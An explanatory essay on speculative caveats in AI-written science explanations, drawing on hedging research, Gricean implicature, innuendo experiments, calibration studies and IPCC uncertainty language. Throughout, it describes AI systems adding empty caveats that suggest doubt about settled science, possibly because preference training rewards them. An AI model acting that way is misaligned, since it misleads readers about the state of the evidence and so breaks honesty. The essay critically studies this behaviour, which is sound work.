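# When speculative caveats in AI-written explanations mislead readers

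## What a caveat says and what can ground it

A caveat is a clause or sentence that limits or qualifies a claim. Scientists attach caveats to their findings, journalists to news of those findings, and AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to the explanations of science they write for the public. A good caveat helps readers judge how far they can rely on a claim. But AI systems sometimes add caveats that suggest doubt where the evidence leaves none, and critics say these mislead readers. Their criticism holds only if some caveats have no basis, readers take them as signs of real doubt, and readers end up with worse beliefs as a result. Critics often also claim that AI systems write such caveats frequently and that their training rewards them for it. Testing any of these claims first requires a way to distinguish caveats that have a basis from those that don't.

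The cause of the seasons makes a convenient example. The Earth's axis leans 23.4° from the upright, measured against the plane of its orbit. In June the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, gets its rays more directly and has summer; in December it leans away and has winter. An AI system could give a student this explanation in at least four ways:

- The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis.
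- The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. The distance to the Sun also varies, by about 3% over the year, but this has only a small effect.
- The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which is 23.4°. I have not checked this figure.
- The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, though scientists may still be debating other causes.

The statement that Earth's tilt causes the seasons is correct without a caveat. NASA gives it without one in *What Causes the Seasons?*, a page for children. The agency hedges only about the origin of the tilt, saying "it is thought" that something large struck the young Earth.

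The sentence about distance adds a true and useful detail. By NASA's figures, the Earth is 91.4 million miles from the Sun at its nearest and 94.5 million at its farthest. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the planet gets about 7% more of it at the nearest point. But that point falls in early January, during the northern winter, so distance cannot explain why northern summers are warm. The US Naval Observatory's *The Seasons and the Earth's Orbit* also concludes that the effect is too weak to cause the seasons, though it might have some influence on how severe they are.

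"I have not checked this figure" tells readers about the writer's checking and makes no claim about astronomy. The clause about debating scientists is a claim about astronomy, but it is unsupported, since astronomers are not studying any rival explanation of the seasons and the clause does not name one.

### Hedges and caveats

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "some evidence suggests". Caveats often contain hedges, but some, such as "I have not checked this figure", do not. A speculative caveat raises a possibility without giving evidence for it, as the clause about debating scientists does. A claim is settled when the relevant experts accept it on strong, converging evidence and no longer research it as an open question. Astronomers still measure the Earth's tilt and its slow drift, but not to find out whether the tilt causes the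 seasons.

The study of hedges began with more interest in vagueness than in doubt. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) used the term for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his examples concern membership of a category. A penguin is "sort of" a bird, whereas a robin plainly is one, and a whale is "technically" a mammal, but none of these sentences suggests that zoologists are in doubt. Later work applied the term more to a speaker's commitment to a claim. The philosophical paper *Hedged testimony* contrasts "The corgi splooted" with "The corgi splooted, I think", which has the same content but commits the speaker to it less firmly. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, with about twice the rate in philosophy as in physics. In the three disciplines where he also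 examined university textbooks, hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. Articles have to win acceptance for new claims, while textbooks mostly set out claims that a field has already accepted.

Hyland's account also shows why a hedge on its own is weak evidence of doubt. A biologist who writes "X may cause Y" could be describing the state of the evidence, guarding a reputation in case the claim fails, or showing courtesy to colleagues who have yet to accept it. Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to pick out a single motive. Guarding a reputation can lead to excessive hedging. Oxford University Press's *The problem with overqualified research* describes an oncology article that used "might" 54 times. In a sample of about 1,000 articles, half of those that used the word used it only once or twice. One sentence in the oncology article had five hedges, two of which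 could be cut with no loss. The essay also warns that authors tend to drop qualifications their data require in abstracts and conclusions, where they want impact.

People write caveats for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and did so long before AI systems learned from their prose. Whether a caveat has a basis is a separate question from why someone wrote it.

### What can stand behind a caveat

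A caveat is grounded if it reflects a gap in the evidence, a limit on the claim's scope, or the writer's own lack of knowledge, and empty otherwise. Each of these three grounds requires a different check.

| Ground | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | "How changes in the Earth's orbit bring on ice ages is still in dispute." | The research on that question |
| The scope of the claim | "The distance to the Sun also varies, but this has only a small effect." | How much the claim covers, and where it stops holding |
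| The writer's knowledge | "I have not checked this figure." | Whether the writer did check, and how reliable the writer is on such figures |

A caveat can be speculative without being empty. If a system writes only that the distance to the Sun may also matter a little, the caveat is speculative because it gives no evidence, but it is grounded because the effect exists. A caveat can also appear to have evidence and still be empty, as when a system supports its doubt about the tilt with a study it has made up. Asking a system to give reasons for its caveats would therefore help only if someone also checks the reasons.

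The grounds for a caveat must also bear on the claim it qualifies. After explaining the seasons, the Naval Observatory's page describes slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt, with periods of roughly 21,000, 41,000 and 100,000 years, and the theory that these changes drive the ice ages. That theory remains controversial. The standard version does not directly predict the strongest cycle in the climate record, which lasts about 100,000 years, and researchers have argued over the mechanism for decades. A writer explaining the ice ages has good reason to add that scientists still debate how the Earth's orbit affects its climate. The same sentence would be true in an explanation of the seasons, but it would have no bearing on the claim. A misplaced caveat like this is probably harder to spot than an invented one, because a reader who looks it up will find a real debate.

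### "I am unsure" and "scientists are unsure"

These two sentences are about different people. Checking the first requires knowing what the writer has read and how often the writer is right about such things, while checking the second requires looking at the research. A student can be unsure why there are seasons even though no astronomer is, and a physicist can be entirely sure that physicists do not know what dark matter consists of. Readers therefore cannot infer a gap in the science from the writer's ignorance, or infer from such a gap what the writer has looked up.

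An expert who follows the research closely often has doubts that are a fair sample of the field's, but a writer who has not looked at the research can't assume the same of their own doubts. Anyone who learns that specialists disagree has a reason to be less sure, but the disagreement is then the ground for the caveat, and the writer can report it directly.

The distinction matters more for AI systems because of how they produce text. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next. It gives each possible continuation a probability, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process. Those probabilities can be spread out, and the model may thus be uncertain, even on a matter scientists have settled, because few training texts cover the topic, the question is oddly worded, or a figure appears in several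 versions across the web.

Developers then train the model further so that people like its answers better. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model treats the probability that a person prefers A as

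1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a large lead for A means near certainty. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A caveat that raises the score will tend to become more frequent, and one that lowers it will tend to disappear. The people who compare the answers may check a caveat against the science, but nothing in the method itself obliges them to.

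A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of reading a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities the model assigned internally to the options matched its accuracy best, the hedges in its prose matched less well, and the percentages it wrote when asked for its confidence matched worst. They also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of the internal probabilities but improved that of the written expressions of confidence. An AI system's "I am not certain" is therefore an imperfect guide even to the model's own uncertainty.

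Good calibration would not rule out empty caveats either. A system might answer 100 easy questions on settled matters and 100 hard ones, stating 80% confidence each time. If it gets all the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones right, it is right 160 times out of 200, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But it has understated its reliability on every settled question. Calibration is measured over a collection of answers, so a well-calibrated system can still express unwarranted doubt about the seasons.

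### How to tell that a claim is settled

Someone can call a caveat about the evidence empty only if they know the claim is settled. For old and elementary science, a textbook is often enough to establish this, for the reason Hyland gives. A university textbook hosted by CUNY, the City University of New York, like NASA, flatly rejects the idea that Earth's changing distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Textbooks lag on newer or contested matters, where bodies that review the research as a whole are better sources.

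The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the most explicit rules for this. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to begin with two separate judgements. One concerns the evidence, which can be limited, medium or robust. The other concerns agreement, which can be low, medium or high. From the two together the authors may assign a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence in this sense is a judgement on whether a finding is valid and has no percentage attached. Where the authors can put a probability on an outcome, they use a second scale:

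| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Under the IPCC guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they lack knowledge. A probability near one half is a finding and needs evidence. Where that evidence is missing, authors should describe the state of the evidence instead. They may also state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, where evidence and understanding are overwhelming.

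In 2013, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report called it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the Sixth Assessment Report (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The second claim is weaker, because it doesn't say that human influence was the dominant cause, but the change from a probability to a statement of fact was deliberate. Carbon Brief's comparison of the two summaries, *IPCC*, quoted the IPCC author Ed Hawkins: "it is a statement of fact, we cannot be any more certain".

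*Confident, likely, or both?* notes complaints that authors applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the boundaries between its scales remain unclear. The chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) calls the language highly specialised. Ordinary readers have not memorised the table of percentages. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers to put upper and lower bounds on the confidence behind hedged AI answers, the average interval was about 23 percentage points wide. The IPCC's terms are more useful for separating settled claims from open ones than as a model for public wording.

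Most sciences have no body like the IPCC. Medical academies, public health agencies and professional societies publish their own assessments, usually with looser vocabularies, and where these are missing one can survey the experts. A survey needs a defensible rule for who counts as an expert, and a question precise enough that every "yes" means the same thing. It also measures only agreement, which the IPCC's guidance rightly keeps separate from evidence. Because members of a group tend to converge on the same view, the guidance suggests that each member of a team write down a personal estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. The IPCC's grid has a separate place for claims with high agreement and limited evidence, and such claims are not settled in the sense used here.

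### Hard cases

"All science is provisional" is true, but it can't ground a caveat on a particular claim because it applies equally to every claim. If a system adds this sentence to all its explanations, the caveat is equally probable whether a claim is settled or open, so readers learn nothing from it about the claim. If the system adds it only to some explanations, readers may well infer that those are less well supported. A caveat about a gap in the evidence has to be grounded in a gap in the evidence for the specific claim. The sentence belongs in an answer about how science works, but it is empty as a caveat on the tilt of the Earth's axis.

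A settled finding can still have open details. It is settled that people have warmed the climate, but not how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The report by Allan and colleagues puts it at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The previous report gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. The question is still open. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) uses the same 2.5 to 4°C range as its reference and calls climate sensitivity one of the most fundamental questions in the field.

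A caveat on the number is therefore grounded, and an answer that gave only 3°C would be worse without it. The caveat "Scientists are still uncertain about human-caused warming" is not grounded, because it applies real uncertainty about the size of an effect to the effect's existence. The whole likely range lies well above zero, so it doesn't support the idea that carbon dioxide does not warm the planet. A writer can avoid this mistake by naming the uncertain quantity and, where possible, giving its range. The 2021 summary does this line by line. Human influence is "very likely" the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s, but there is only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" for its part in the loss of Antarctic ice.

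Experts sometimes accept a view and later give it up. Until the 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid. In 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* from patients' stomachs. Over the following decade, trials showed that antibiotics against it kept ulcers from coming back, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. An AI system in 1980 that described stress and acid as the causes, without a caveat, would have been wrong, as most doctors were.

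The ulcer case counts against any definition that rests on acceptance alone, but less against one that also requires strong, converging evidence. Drugs that lowered stomach acid healed ulcers, which was good evidence that acid played a part. But the ulcers commonly returned when patients stopped taking the drugs, and the evidence for stress as the underlying cause was never strong. A writer in 1980 could have grounded a caveat by pointing to those relapses and adding that no one had explained them. "Scientists may yet find another cause" would have turned out true, but it would have been ungrounded unless the writer had the relapses or something like them in mind. Whether a caveat is grounded depends on the evidence at the time of writing, since otherwise any vague doubt would count as grounded if the accepted view was later overturned.

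This answer is a little too reassuring, because such weaknesses are easier to see in hindsight. Some claims that pass the test today will presumably turn out to be wrong. Anyone who lists settled claims to check AI answers against should date the list, record the evidence for each claim, and expect to remove a few.

*A single dissenting study.* For almost any well-researched claim, someone can find a paper that reports the opposite. Chance alone produces such papers. If 100 teams test for an effect that does not exist, at the usual 5% threshold, about five will report finding it. How much one dissenting study should count depends on how strong the earlier evidence is. Suppose the earlier evidence puts the odds in favour of a claim at 1,000 to 1, and the new result is 20 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, which is a generous figure for a single study. The odds drop to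 50 to 1, and the claim is still about 98% probable. If the odds had started at 10 to 1, the same study would have moved them to 2 to 1 against the claim, and an explanation that left it out would mislead.

So the study makes "one study found otherwise" true, but it doesn't by itself justify suggesting that the field is in doubt. A writer who mentions the study can also say how large it was and whether other teams got the same result. Marshall and Warren were dissenters too, but other groups were able to find the bacterium, and the treatment worked in the trials.

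A language model learns from text collected up to some date, and unless it can search for newer material, it has no access to what came later. "My information may be out of date" is therefore a caveat about the writer's knowledge, and whether it has a ground depends on how fast the subject changes. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air averaged 410 parts per million in 2019 and rises every year, so a model that gives the figure from memory should also give the year it applies to. The tilt of Earth's axis varies by a few degrees over about 41,000 years, so a model that missed the last two years has missed nothing that matters on that subject, and the caveat would be empty in practice even though the model has a cutoff.

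Many claims fall between these two. The IPCC changed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021 and could change it again in the Seventh Assessment Report, which it is now preparing. If a model has older training data, its explanation would ideally identify the report its range comes from and mention that a later one may have revised it. But it should not state that the science is still evolving just because the model has a training cutoff. That is a claim about climatologists' work, and the cutoff date is not evidence for it.

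## How a caveat can mislead even when it is true

In the seasons example, the clause "though scientists may still be debating other causes" has no basis, but it is hard to call it false, because "may" allows for the chance that they are not. A student who reads it will probably still come away thinking that there is some doubt about the tilt. The argument that such a caveat misleads has four steps:

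1. Readers assume that a writer mentions only what is relevant to the question.
2. In an explanation, a remark about scientific doubt is relevant only if there is doubt worth mentioning.
3. So a reader who meets such a remark infers that there is doubt worth mentioning.
4. If the claim is settled, there is none, and the reader now has a false belief, even if every sentence was true.

Most of this is about how people read, so it could hold for some readers and some caveats but fail for others.

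### Why readers look for a point

The idea that readers assume relevance comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he is doing quite well, he likes his colleagues, and "he hasn't been to prison yet". The last part is true of most people who work in banks, but the listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned it. One likely reason is that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice calls this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it.

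Grice explains implicatures by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate. They say as much as the purpose requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and try to be clear. A listener who assumes this can work out the hint about the friend. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but it would be relevant if the speaker thought the friend dishonest. The speaker knows the listener can see this and does nothing to stop the listener from drawing that conclusion. A student reading about the seasons can reason in the same way. A remark about debating scientists doesn't help explain why summers are warm unless the debate bears on the explanation, so the student can infer that it does.

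Grice was unsure whether he needed a separate rule against saying too much, since a speaker who does so may only be wasting time. But he noted that listeners may look for a point in the extra information and be misled when it has none. An empty caveat, one the writer has no specific reason to add, invites this mistake. The speaker at the start of Grice's paper breaks the rule of relevance openly and expects the listener to notice, but the reader of an empty caveat has no sign that the writer has broken a rule.

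On Grice's account, a speaker can say something true while implying something false. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul uses a similar distinction to separate lying from misleading, and argues that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them. An AI system may intend neither, but the student ends up with the same false belief.

Rewording the caveat usually won't help either, because most implicatures of this kind depend on the content of the remark and its context, not its exact wording. "Scientists might not fully agree on the causes" suggests the same doubt as the original clause. Readers may also interpret that doubt differently, because several different facts would make the remark relevant. One student may conclude that the tilt is only one of several causes, and another that the textbooks are about to change.

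A writer can cancel an implicature by adding that it does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes one of Grice's earlier examples, in which someone makes a guarded statement about seeing something red. The guarded wording suggests some reason for doubt, but the speaker can add that they don't mean to imply any. A writer could likewise add to the seasons caveat that no serious scientist doubts the role of the tilt, but it would be simpler to delete the caveat.

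Insisting that a claim is certain can also raise doubts about it. Grice describes a speaker who, when asked whether something is true, volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. If the listener takes this as deliberate, it suggests that the matter is to some degree controversial. An answer that called Earth's tilt "absolutely, unquestionably" the cause of the seasons could therefore make a student wonder whether the claim is disputed. It is probably safest to state most settled claims plainly.

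### What the hedge adds

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue that hedges such as "may" weaken a speaker's commitment by conveying that the speaker does not know. One piece of evidence is that "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" sounds fine, whereas "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" sounds strange. If people were free to hedge what they know, the second sentence should sound normal.

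According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it is true. A hedge signals instead that the speaker, or someone else, falls short of knowing. Readers of "the seasons may come from the tilt" must then decide who is unsure. Explanations of science rarely mention the writer, so many readers will presumably conclude that scientists are. *Hedged testimony* adds that a hedge changes which attitude the hearer is justified in forming. If so, a student left only half convinced that the tilt causes the seasons has correctly read a misleading sentence.

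Some philosophers think that people may properly assert things they find likely but don't know. If they are right, a writer has even less need to hedge a settled claim.

Benton and van Elswyk also show how a hedge can make a sentence hard to attack. If "Jane probably left the party" answers the question of who left, someone can object that it is false because only Jack left. If it answers the question of who *probably* left, they have to object that Jane was unlikely to have left. The same words can thus be a guarded statement about Jane or a plain statement about a probability. A student is likely to read "scientists may still be debating other causes" as a guarded statement about a debate. If an astronomer points out that there is no debate, the writer can switch to the other reading and reply that the sentence mentioned only a possibility. The hedge also reduces the writer's responsibility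 for the claim, as Benton and van Elswyk argue.

### Experiments on innuendo

Psychologists have since tested whether people draw the inferences Grice described. The best-known work is by Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie (1981), who had people read headlines about individuals and then give their impressions of those individuals. Some headlines accused the person outright, some asked whether the person had done wrong, some denied it, and some were neutral. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) summarises the finding that people tended to infer guilt from the questions and even from the denials. The inference from denials fits Grice's account well, because a newspaper has little reason to deny something that nobody has alleged.

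According to Kapferer, who has written about rumours and denials, research found that innuendo was less persuasive than a direct accusation but still left a negative impression. This suggests that a speculative caveat such as "scientists may still be debating other causes" would leave readers with more doubt than no caveat, but less than a statement that scientists reject the tilt explanation.

To look more closely at the inference, Swann and colleagues played 155 male students recordings of an interview with a young woman. One set of questions assumed she was outgoing, for instance by asking what she would do to liven up a party, and another assumed she was shy. Some students heard only the questions, with her answers cut out. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher meant more extroverted, they rated her 4.98 after the first set and 3.77 after the second. Students who heard no interview rated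 her 4.40.

These listeners had learned nothing about the woman, and they recognised that the questions were slanted. Yet the more slanted they thought the questions were, the more extreme their judgements of her tended to be (a correlation of 0.41). Swann and colleagues suggest that the listeners assumed the interviewer must have known something to ask such questions. This is the same inference as in the third step of the argument, but drawn from a leading question instead of a caveat.

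Later studies used political claims. According to the press report *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018), Lyons, Merola and Reifler tested about 1,000 people and found that implication alone could significantly increase belief in false claims. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) gave people news dispatches about a fictional Alaska state senator. Innuendo about misconduct lowered their opinion of him, and evidence against the innuendo did not reverse this effect. Correcting an empty caveat afterwards may therefore be less effective than leaving it out.

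Some people exploit this deliberately. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre, describes *Plandemic*, a video that cast doubt on whether the coronavirus pandemic was real and significant, often by asking questions that hinted at sinister answers. It adds that people who question an expert consensus in this way present themselves as being as well informed as the experts. A caveat about what scientists are debating similarly implies that the writer has followed the debate.

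The experiments make the third step plausible, but they are only indirect evidence about caveats. An accusation affects what people believe partly because they are quick to think badly of strangers and politicians. Few readers have similar feelings about a scientific topic like the Earth's axis, so the experiments can't show how much a caveat in a scientific explanation changes what readers believe.

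### Raising a possibility

A caveat might also do harm even if readers infer nothing about why the writer included it. In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) tries to explain how people can know so much when they can almost never rule out every way of being wrong. He argues that someone knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". A jury can know that the accused fired the fatal shot although nobody has ruled out that a well-trained dog fired it. If the victim's mortal enemy had been the world's greatest dog trainer, the jury could no longer properly ignore that possibility.

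The same test works for caveats. A real gap in the evidence would give a writer a reason to mention another cause, just as the trainer gives the jury a reason to take the dog seriously. But under Lewis's Rule of Attention, people who attend to a possibility are no longer ignoring it, so even a far-fetched one counts against their knowledge until they rule it out. On this view, a student who knew that Earth's tilt causes the seasons could lose that knowledge by reading about "other causes", because the student cannot rule out causes that the caveat does not name.

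Lewis thinks the loss is temporary, because people soon go back to ignoring such possibilities. This can happen quickly if the person who raised the possibility withdraws it. In his example, someone suggests suspecting the butler after confusing him with a previous butler who had a criminal record. When the mistake comes out, everyone can tacitly agree to drop the subject. If a caveat in an AI answer rests on a similar mistake, a student reading alone may never find out.

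Other philosophers reject the Rule of Attention, and Lewis concedes that he and they have reached a standoff. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* argues that his way of reconciling the rule with the rest of his theory makes the theory unworkable. This disagreement has limited bearing on caveats. Lewis himself says that jurors mainly need to work out how strongly to believe each possibility, whether or not they can truly be said to know. The same is true of students, and merely mentioning a possibility gives them no reason to believe it more strongly. The argument from relevance better explains why they might believe it more strongly after reading a caveat.

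### Four objections

One objection is that readers may skip stock phrases. Someone who sees the same notice under every answer, such as a warning that the system can make mistakes, soon stops treating it as a comment on any particular answer. The objection is correct for standing notices, and Grice's account can explain why, since a remark that appears whatever the topic can't be there because of the topic. The objection is weaker for caveats that mention the subject of the answer, because these look as if they were written for it. Readers who skip caveats will also miss any that are real.

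Readers may also take a caveat as politeness. Grice counts "Be polite" among the other rules people follow in conversation, and Hyland found that scientists hedge partly out of courtesy to colleagues. If a student has just said that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, "I think it may be the tilt" is a gentle correction, and the student may well understand it that way. But a student who simply asks why there are seasons has made no mistake to correct gently. Politeness also explains "I think" better than it explains a statement about what astronomers are debating.

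A caveat can mislead even readers who don't credit a machine with intentions. They need only believe that the system tends to add such caveats when there is doubt, just as people learn from a thermometer without thinking that it intends anything. Strictly speaking, the caveat may then carry no implicature, because Grice's definition requires a speaker who thinks that the listener can work out the hint, and a reader who sees the system as a text predictor may not assume that it thinks this.

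A second experiment by Swann and colleagues shows that the effect depends on that belief. They told half of 198 male students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. Among those who heard only the questions, the effect vanished, with ratings of 4.10 after the "outgoing" questions and 4.12 after the "shy" ones. Students who weren't told about the fishbowl gave 5.05 and 3.74. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, found a similar result among people who had watched slides of an accident. Leading questions with no named source made them "remember" things the questions presupposed, but the effect disappeared when the questions supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer.

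In the research Kapferer summarizes, by contrast, innuendo kept its effect even when it came from sources with low credibility. The findings may be compatible, because a disreputable newspaper could still have heard something, whereas a draw from a fishbowl contains no information about the woman. Whether an AI system's caveat misleads would then depend on whether readers see it as more like the newspaper's innuendo or the draw. People who ask a system to explain science presumably think it knows some, so most of them probably see its caveats as more like the newspaper's innuendo.

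Knowing that the questions were drawn at random from a fishbowl also no longer kept the questions from influencing the students once they heard the woman's answers. They then rated her 4.76 or 3.81, depending on the questions. Similarly, a student might recognise a caveat as a habit of the system but ask, out of curiosity, what the other causes are. If the system produces a fluent list, the student may find the list harder to dismiss than the caveat.

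Finally, fallibilism does not require a caveat on every claim, though a fallibilist may want one. Fallibilists hold that people can know things without ruling out every possibility of error, so a writer can state what is known without mentioning a remote chance of error. Lewis's opponents in the dispute about attention are fallibilists, and they deny that a far-fetched possibility becomes relevant just because someone has brought it up. A writer who qualifies everything anyway will not mislead a reader who knows about the policy, but the caveats will be as uninformative as "all science is provisional".

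### A careful writer and a reflexive one

Most writers fall somewhere between qualifying only what deserves it and qualifying everything. A small calculation with invented rates shows what readers lose as writers move toward qualifying everything. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are settled and 200 are open. A careful writer and a reflexive writer both put a caveat suggesting doubt on 80% of the open claims, but the careful writer also puts one on 5% of the settled claims, and the reflexive writer on 60%.

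| | Careful writer | Reflexive writer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled claims with a caveat | 40 | 480 |
| Open claims with a caveat | 160 | 160 |
| Probability that a claim with a caveat is settled | 40/200 = 0.20 | 480/640 = 0.75 |
| Probability that a claim without a caveat is settled | 760/800 = 0.95 | 320/360 = 0.89 |
| Information from seeing whether there is a caveat | 0.35 bits | 0.02 bits |

The last row measures how much the presence or absence of a caveat reduces a reader's uncertainty. If a claim has probability p of being settled, the uncertainty in bits is

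H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the reader is sure. Before looking for a caveat, the reader has an uncertainty of H(0.80) = 0.72 bits. With the careful writer, the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × H(0.20) + 0.8 × H(0.95) = 0.37 bits, so the reader has gained 0.35. With the reflexive writer it is 0.64 × H(0.75) + 0.36 × H(0.89) = 0.70 bits, a gain of only 0.02. The reflexive writer flags just as many open claims, but they are lost among 480 false alarms.

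The harm this does depends on how readers treat the caveats. One reader might trust them, taking every claim with a caveat as open and every other claim as settled. Another might have learned to ignore them and take every claim as settled.

| Reader | Writer | Settled claims taken as open | Open claims taken as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts caveats | Careful | 40 | 40 |
| Trusts caveats | Reflexive | 480 | 40 |
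| Ignores caveats | Either | 0 | 200 |

The trusting reader makes only 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims with the careful writer, but the reflexive writer misleads this reader about 480 settled claims. The reader who ignores caveats avoids that harm but misses all 200 open claims, including the 160 that the writer flagged.

Ignoring the reflexive writer's caveats is still the sensible choice. Even a reader who knew the exact rates could not make fewer mistakes, because this writer's claims with caveats are settled three times out of four. But readers may carry the habit over to careful writers, where it raises mistakes from 80 to 200. A reader who has learned from an AI system to skip caveats may pay too little attention to a doctor's warning that the evidence for a treatment is thin.

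The result depends on what share of the claims are settled. If only half were, a claim with a reflexive caveat would be settled with probability 0.43, and one without with probability 0.67. Readers would then make 400 mistakes per 1,000 claims if they trusted the caveats and 500 if they ignored them. Reflexive caveats therefore do the most damage in elementary science, where nearly everything is settled.

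The calculation also treats all caveats as alike, although a reader can learn to skip "scientists may still be debating this" but notice "the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C". If a writer's real caveats name the uncertain quantity, readers can pick them out even from a text with many empty ones.

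## What hedged science writing does to readers

The innuendo experiments tested accusations and leading questions, but researchers in science communication have tested caveats directly. In a typical study, some people read a short news story about a scientific finding, others read the same story with a caveat, and both groups answer the same questions. The researchers write the stories or adapt them from real news, so the studies measure how readers treat caveats in human writing.

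A caveat may lead a reader to believe a claim less but think better of the writer. It therefore helps to distinguish belief in the claim, trust in its source, intention to act on it, and understanding of what is uncertain. An empty caveat mainly distorts belief and understanding, and it can do so even if the reader still trusts the writer.

Researchers rarely measure how well readers understand hedged science writing. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 publications with 68 experiments and almost 39,000 participants, but deliberately left out experiments on how correctly people understood a message. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled the results of 43 articles and sorted the outcomes into perceived uncertainty, credibility,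 attitudes and intentions, with no category for understanding. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* is one of the few exceptions. It reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States of different ways to explain an uncertain result. Otherwise, we mostly have to infer what readers think a caveat means from questions that researchers asked for other reasons.

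### Four kinds of uncertainty

Some of the best evidence on how hedging affects readers comes from Gustafson and Rice (2019), *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*. They gave 2,247 Americans a one-page news article about new research, which reported that one of three things was harming farmers and farm workers: climate change, laws on labelling genetically modified food, or long contact with vibrating machinery. One version had no caveat, and each of the others repeated one kind of uncertainty in four places, starting with the subheading.

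| Kind of uncertainty | Words in the subheading | How far readers thought scientists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no caveat) | 4.67 |
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | "although much is still unknown" | 4.37 |
| Technical: a measured range | "somewhere between 5% and 22%" | 4.38 |
| Scientific: any finding may change | "although future research may change this" | 4.41 |
| Consensus: experts disagree | "although some experts disagree" | 2.98 |

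The last column shows average ratings, where higher numbers mean more agreement. Readers clearly noticed the statement that experts disagree. But the other three caveats also lowered the ratings by about 0.3 points each, although none mentioned disagreement. These drops are small but statistically significant, and they fit the argument from relevance. Some readers who learn that much is unknown apparently infer that experts disagree.

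Readers also took the remark about future research as information about this particular finding. They rated how free of gaps scientists' knowledge was at 2.71 on average, compared with 4.19 when the article had no caveat and 2.15 when it said outright that much was unknown. This seems to be evidence that readers do not dismiss "all science is provisional" as a truism. However, the version with the remark also called the findings preliminary and said that strong conclusions would require repeated study, so those statements may have lowered the rating.

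The caveats changed readers' beliefs much less than they changed these perceptions. The version of the article accounted for about 13% of the variation in how far readers thought scientists agreed, but no more than 2% of the variation in belief, credibility or intentions, after allowing for other differences between readers. On climate change, reported disagreement lowered belief in the claim by 0.20 standard deviations and the credibility of its source by 0.25, compared with no caveat. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) On vibrating machinery, reported disagreement lowered credibility compared with the other three kinds of uncertainty. On food labelling, none of the caveats had a clear effect, perhaps because readers already thought scientists disagreed about genetically modified food. The other three kinds of uncertainty had no consistent effect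 on any topic, and none of the four reliably changed what readers intended to do.

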